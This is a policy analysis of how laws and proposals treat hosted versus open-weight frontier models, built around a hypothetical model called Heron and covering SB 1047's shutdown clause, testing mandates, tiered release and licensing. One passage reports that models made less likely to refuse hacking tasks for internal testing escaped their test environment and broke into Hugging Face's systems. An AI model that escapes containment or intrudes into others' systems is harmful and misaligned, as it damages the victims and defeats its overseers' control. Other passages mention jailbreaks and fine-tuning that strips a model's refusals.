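| Law or commitment | Status on 5 December 2026 | Heron through an API | Heron as open weights |
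|---|---|---|---|
| EU general duties | Binding | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary and EU representative | The same; only Heron Mini gets the open-source exemption |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Binding | Notify, test, reduce risk, report incidents and secure the model | The same, but most risk reduction has to come before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | One way to show compliance | The same; the commitment to secure the weights ends when they are public |
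| EU rules for chatbots | Binding | The company, for its own chatbot | Whoever builds the chatbot |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports | The same, with no duty to secure weights after release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
| US export controls | Binding | Normally no licence, but the government may demand one | None once the weights are public without restrictions |
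| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safety team and outside auditor, if the company joins | The same |
| US federal bills | Proposed | No duties yet | No duties yet |
| China's rules for public services | Binding | The company, if it serves the Chinese public | Whoever offers the service |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | No penalties | No penalties |
| China's draft export controls, if the developer were Chinese | Proposed, with advance registration already required | Foreign use through the API not covered | Exempt once public; a simplified licence might be needed before that |

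## Should one framework govern both?

Heron's developer has much the same legal duties whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights, although it has far less control over the model once the weights are published. Some people want identical rules for open-weight and hosted models, while others want stricter or looser rules for open weights. They sometimes misunderstand each other because "the same framework" can mean three different things.

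### Three meanings of "the same framework"

- The same risk limit: no release, open or hosted, may add more than a certain amount of danger.
- The same tests: every sufficiently capable model goes through the same examination before release.
- The same duties: every developer has to do the same things, such as monitoring users and reporting incidents.

An example with invented numbers shows how a single risk limit can treat hosted and open-weight models differently. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use Heron to break into hospitals' networks, and a government will allow a release only if it gives fewer than 50 of them real help that they could not get elsewhere. On the hosted version, account checks and filters stop 97% of them, so 30 get help. Once the weights are public, refusals are no longer an obstacle, but 60% of the would-be attackers still lack the skill or the hardware, so 400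 get help. Only the hosted version passes. To pass, an open-weight model would have to be less capable than Heron.

The result depends on how well the safeguards work and what is already available. If its filters stopped only 60% of attackers, the hosted version would fail by the same margin. If an equally capable model were already on Hugging Face, most of the 400 could get the same help anyway, and publishing Heron might be acceptable. So someone can support both a single risk limit and stricter capability thresholds for open weights.

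Some tests can also apply to both the open-weight and hosted versions of a model. A regulator can measure what either version could do for someone who has defeated its refusals. This matters for hosted models too, since attackers jailbreak them and could steal their weights. The regulator can also measure how long experts take to get past the hosted version's filters, but this test would be of little use for published weights because users can delete the filters.

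### Which duties survive release

Common duties cause the most trouble. The table takes five that legislators often consider.

| Duty | Hosted Heron | Open-weight Heron | What a law could ask of the open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before release and at any time afterwards | Fully possible before release; later tests can only warn people | Test a copy with its refusals removed before publishing |
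| Report incidents | From its own logs and from outsiders | Only what outsiders tell it | Provide a contact for reports and pass them on |
| Monitor users | Possible | Impossible for private copies | Nothing; outside hosts can monitor their own customers |
| Correct faults | For all customers at once | Can publish a fix, which users may ignore | Publish the fix and alert known hosts |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible, apart from deleting its own page | Nothing after release; it can only decide not to publish |

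A law that imposed all five duties in identical words would effectively ban open release, because open-weight developers cannot meet the duties of monitoring and withdrawal. A legislature might want to ban the release of the most dangerous models, but it should do that openly and on evidence, because an impossible duty also blocks harmless models. If the law instead excused open-weight developers from those two duties, they would have fewer duties for the product that is harder to control, and some companies might publish weights partly to avoid the work.

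### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed such a duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

The bill's wording on shutdowns changed. In June 2024, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". On a plain reading, the condition about control applied only to the derivatives. The developer of a hosted Heron could have complied by switching off its servers, but the developer of an open-weight Heron might have needed to build an off switch that no user could remove into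 the weights, which nobody knows how to do.

In a coalition letter from the software trade association SIIA (2024), industry groups had already objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. Opponents also feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights, leaving startups with nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The committee replied that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers themselves control, and that downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch". Transformer's *Wiener* reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said much the same and promised an amendment.

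The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limits the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This limit shifted the heavier burden from developers that publish weights to those that host their models. A company hosting Heron would have had to maintain a working shutdown system and consider whether using it might disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that had published the weights would have needed to be able to stop only its own copies. Under either wording, no one could have stopped the copies that other people had downloaded.

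Other duties in the final text still covered models running outside the developer's own servers. The developer had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It also had to make such harm traceable to the model, "to the extent reasonably possible". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that open-weight models at the frontier could not have met the bill's monitoring and post-release obligations. This seems too strong for the final text, which mostly required reasonable effort rather than success. But a developer would not have known what a court considered reasonable until someone sued, and a cautious company might have kept its weights private for that reason alone.

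Mozilla (2024), writing to Wiener with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a word processor adds little to what a kidnapper can already do, whereas AI might supply a skill the criminal lacks. Their broader principle, that duties should match each party's ability to cause or prevent harm, is more persuasive.

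A bipartisan "kill switch" bill introduced in the House in 2026 would authorize orders to suspend an AI system's operations or shut it down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. It would also require companies to preserve records, including weights and usage data, for investigators. A company can obey a shutdown order for a model it hosts, but an order covering downloaded weights would have to go to everyone running a copy.

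### Equal tests for capable models

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks are dangers from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.) He says governments should not decide in advance whether open models are riskier or whether developers can reduce the risk, because testing should show this. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

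This position is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to settle the argument about openness first. Developers can publish open-weight models that prove harmless, while providers of dangerous hosted models still face scrutiny even if they keep the weights private. In August, Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that companies should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release weights. Amodei also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

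But using the same tests for both leaves open what should happen when a model does badly, and Amodei's statement sets no pass mark. If tests showed that Heron could plan a serious cyberattack, the developer of the hosted version could add a filter and have it tested again, while the developer of the open-weight version would have to change the model or keep the weights private. Amodei would presumably answer that this difference is fair if it comes from evidence. That is a good answer, but in practice it would often mean a stricter threshold for releasing weights.

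Anthropic sells access to closed models, and mandatory testing would cost it proportionally less than it would cost a small competitor. The tighter chip controls Amodei also wants would hinder its Chinese rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. His motives are a good reason to examine the details, especially who sets the threshold, but they do not show that testing is a bad idea.

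### Lower thresholds for open weights

The framework that the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published in November 2026 does set stricter thresholds for open weights from the start. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and who oversees them;
- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to groups with a developer's resources;
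- enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible, which for open weights includes the most that a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what a society's resilience can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous today and acceptable once hospitals have repaired their networks. Open weights reach every kind of attacker and setting at once, so they cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model would. The invented figures for Heron lead to the same conclusion.

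A developer then places its model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even altered copies pose an acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. A hosted provider could rely on identity checks and filters, but an open-weight developer would have to restrict the release itself, perhaps to an API or to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If it publishes a model and later discovers that the model belongs in the red zone, it can rely only on outside defences.

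The scheme's main weakness is that it gives no numbers for combining the dimensions. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", so a company that wants to publish could rate its own model green. Resilience is especially hard to assess because a developer cannot publish weights in only one country. A model that Finland could cope with may be too dangerous for a country with few security specialists.

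Tse and colleagues offer a partial remedy by basing the scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the leading closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far below them would need only light checks. Outsiders can verify roughly where a model stands. A regulator could start from this framework but would have to turn it into measurable rules before enforcing it.

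They also admit that the contrast with hosted models is less sharp in practice, because customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They leave out the risk of a model escaping human control because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

Z.ai benefits commercially from releasing open-weight models, so its support for limits on them deserves some credit. But the limits have put little burden on the company so far, because no outside body enforces them.

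### No special limits on open weights

Rumours of American restrictions after the release of Kimi K3 led to an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

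One of their arguments is that when weights are public, many companies can offer the same model and have to compete on price and service. Customers can leave a host without giving up the model they have adapted. Chip makers and cloud companies also compete to run the model.

Another argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A theft, a hidden fault or a government order at one provider can affect all its customers, as happened when Fable 5 was suspended six weeks earlier. A case from the same month supports the related claim that closed models are not safe by default. OpenAI disclosed that models made less likely to refuse hacking tasks for internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), OpenAI took about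 ten days to identify the problem, while Hugging Face's defenders had to use commercial models that restricted the skills they needed.

Open weights can create single points of failure too, so a variety of models protects customers better than openness alone. Tse and colleagues point out that if many products are built on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product that uses it.

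Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed its claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. He also disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which he thinks is at least as likely to be false as true, particularly in biology. The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a company can recall its product, but published weights can't be recalled, so the first clear evidence might come too late for anyone to do anything about the cause.

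Defenders of the letter could reply that it also supports rigorous evaluation, and that a ban would certainly do harm now to prevent a harm that may never happen. But the letter does not cover what should happen when an open-weight model is the first to have a dangerous new ability, which is when a restriction would achieve the most.

Many signatories would gain from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to run them on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and smaller signatories such as Baseten host models built by others. But Google and OpenAI, which earn money from proprietary models, held back at first but later signed too, so commercial interest does not predict every company's position.

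### Duties that follow control

Ball (2025) says a central choice in AI policy is whether to regulate models or their uses. Dries Buytaert's essay on dri.es avoids that choice by making each party responsible for what it controls. Developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody has corrupted it, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

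Buytaert takes road safety as his model, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He once wanted software to have something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He now thinks this is the wrong approach, because the agency approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses to approve.

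Nobel and colleagues go into more detail on liability. They divide an AI system into components, including its training data, weights, operating records and applications, each of which can be more or less open. They argue that American law now rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes dangerous weights "as is" can say it had no control over what others did with them, while one that publishes its safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence against it. They suggest weakening the legal defences of those who recklessly distribute high-risk components and protecting those who disclose information that helps others check a system.

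Making responsibility follow control is difficult for open-weight models because developers give up control when they publish the weights. If only those who could have intervened on the day of an attack were held responsible, the company whose decision made the attack possible would be excused. Buytaert therefore treats publication itself as a decision the developer controls. In exceptional cases, he would let a government block a release, given clear evidence that it would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would.

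The test is hard to meet because a government would need clear evidence about a disaster that has not happened, and a developer could always argue that a rival will soon publish something similar. Governments that adopt the test will need mandatory testing of models to produce the evidence, so Buytaert's approach depends on something like Amodei's.

Recent state laws have moved away from dividing duties among several parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors.

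Buytaert co-founded Acquia, a company closely associated with his open-source project Drupal, and says he firmly favours open weights. Nobel and colleagues are academics, though Sharma sits on a Microsoft committee on responsible AI and Rozenshtein consults on technology policy.

### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that how open a model is should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay fully open. The most capable might be available only to vetted researchers, or in a sandbox, where people can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Some might be too dangerous for any level of openness.

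The report gives an example of why voluntary judgements are not enough. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed to determine whether they were.

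*Beyond the Binary* recommends that government safety institutes develop such standards, using what the British institute calls a safety case. This is a precise claim about safety, together with evidence and an argument connecting the two. For Heron, the claim might be that a person without training in biology could not use even an altered copy to make a known pathogen. The evidence would come from giving such people altered copies and measuring their progress on harmless substitute tasks.

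Tiers give a regulator more choices than yes or no, but weights downloaded by vetted users can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did. A sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave the developer's machines, but it rules out much of the private use that makes open weights valuable. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe is harder on them than requiring a government to show that it is dangerous. That burden is defensible for the few models near the frontier but would be unreasonable for thousands of small ones.

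The think tank has no model to sell, but companies that host models have a commercial reason to favour the middle tiers, because customers in those tiers need someone to host the model.

### Licences and bans

Hardly anyone in this debate calls for a ban on all open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* comes closest, opposing open release of the most capable systems. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the US Commerce Department discussed the narrower step of putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

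Licensing has advocates in Congress. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would mandate government testing, impose steep daily fines on violators, and have the Department of Energy plan a permanent system of federal oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The best argument for licensing is that only a check before publication can prevent an irreversible mistake, and a company under pressure from competitors may not choose to wait.

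Critics worry about giving officials that much discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier models, reportedly completed in August but not published, is voluntary in name only. An informal licence with unpublished conditions is worse than a formal one, because a developer cannot prepare for it or easily challenge a refusal. A statute could fix this with published tests, deadlines and appeals. It would also need the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends.

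Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that such a pause does not require banning open weights, because the greatest danger comes from leading laboratories using their strongest internal models to build still stronger ones. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument is still a useful reminder that a rule triggered by release does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

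### Three problems for every proposal

Each proposal has to address developers in other countries, costs that small developers cannot afford, and harm caused by people nobody can identify.

| Proposal | Developer abroad | Small developer | Untraceable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tests | Needs other governments to take part | Exempt below the threshold | Can prevent a dangerous release |
| Lower thresholds for open weights | Needs foreign developers to adopt them | Light checks far below the frontier | Can prevent a dangerous release |
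| No special limits | Nothing to enforce | No added cost | Relies on defenders |
| Duties that follow control | Can reach local hosts and product builders | Depends on how far liability extends | May leave nobody to hold responsible |
| Tiered release | Needs shared standards | May have to pay for vetting or a sandbox | Limits who gets the most dangerous models |
| Licensing | Cannot stop publication abroad | High cost unless exempt | Can prevent a dangerous release |

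Foreign developers are the hardest problem for any rule about release because, as Hedlin points out, most capable open-weight models are Chinese. During the debate on SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats warned that a Californian restriction would not stop people from publishing a model in another state and making it available in California. A national restriction would likewise not stop people from publishing models abroad. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also be at risk. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai gives some support to this view, since in it a Chinese developer accepts that some weights should stay private.

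Without an agreement, governments can act only on what is within their reach. Mishcon de Reya argues that computing power is the only thing they can realistically control, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs nothing to copy. Khawam thinks export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Duties that follow control have an advantage here, because a French regulator can require a host in Paris to check its customers even though it cannot make Moonshot withdraw Kimi K3.

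The dispute over distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, complicates the treatment of foreign models. Amodei wants governments to act against companies that distill on an industrial scale, and American officials describe Chinese distillation as theft. The industry letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts targeted action against unlawful copying, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim, though a contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would restrict even models that developers built independently.

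Distillation is a poor basis for a safety rule, though it matters to trade policy. A company can produce a harmless model by distillation or train a dangerous one from scratch. If Heron's developer had copied some of Claude's answers, Anthropic might deserve compensation, but regulators would still have to test what Heron can do.

The cost of complying with safety rules could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. If a full set of safety tests costs $3 million, that is 0.15% of the annual revenue of Heron's developer but half the annual revenue of a startup that takes in $6 million. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposes, protects most startups and universities, but not a small team that builds a very capable model cheaply, and there will be more such teams as methods improve. Governments could pay for the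 tests themselves, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

Weak rules can also entrench large companies. Nobel and colleagues note that a company can publish a model's weights but charge for the cloud services and expertise people need to use them, so customers still become dependent on the company. The big closed laboratories also do not always want the same rules. Axios reports that Anthropic had supported a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

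Assigning responsibility works least well when nobody can trace who caused the harm. Imagine that someone alters Heron, an open-weight model, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then posts the result under a false name, and a stranger uses it to shut down a hospital in Lyon. The hospital cannot sue the attacker or the person who altered the model, because nobody knows who they are. Heron's developer can say that it tested the model properly and that its licence disclaims liability. If Heron had been a hosted model, its provider's logs might have led investigators to an account, though that account might have been opened with a stolen card.

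Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible in such a case. Nobel and colleagues consider making hosting platforms liable when they could have foreseen and prevented the misuse. That would give the Lyon hospital someone to sue, but platforms might then refuse to host anything risky, including models that security teams need. Extending liability to developers has a similar drawback, since volunteer projects, unlike large companies, cannot afford years of litigation.
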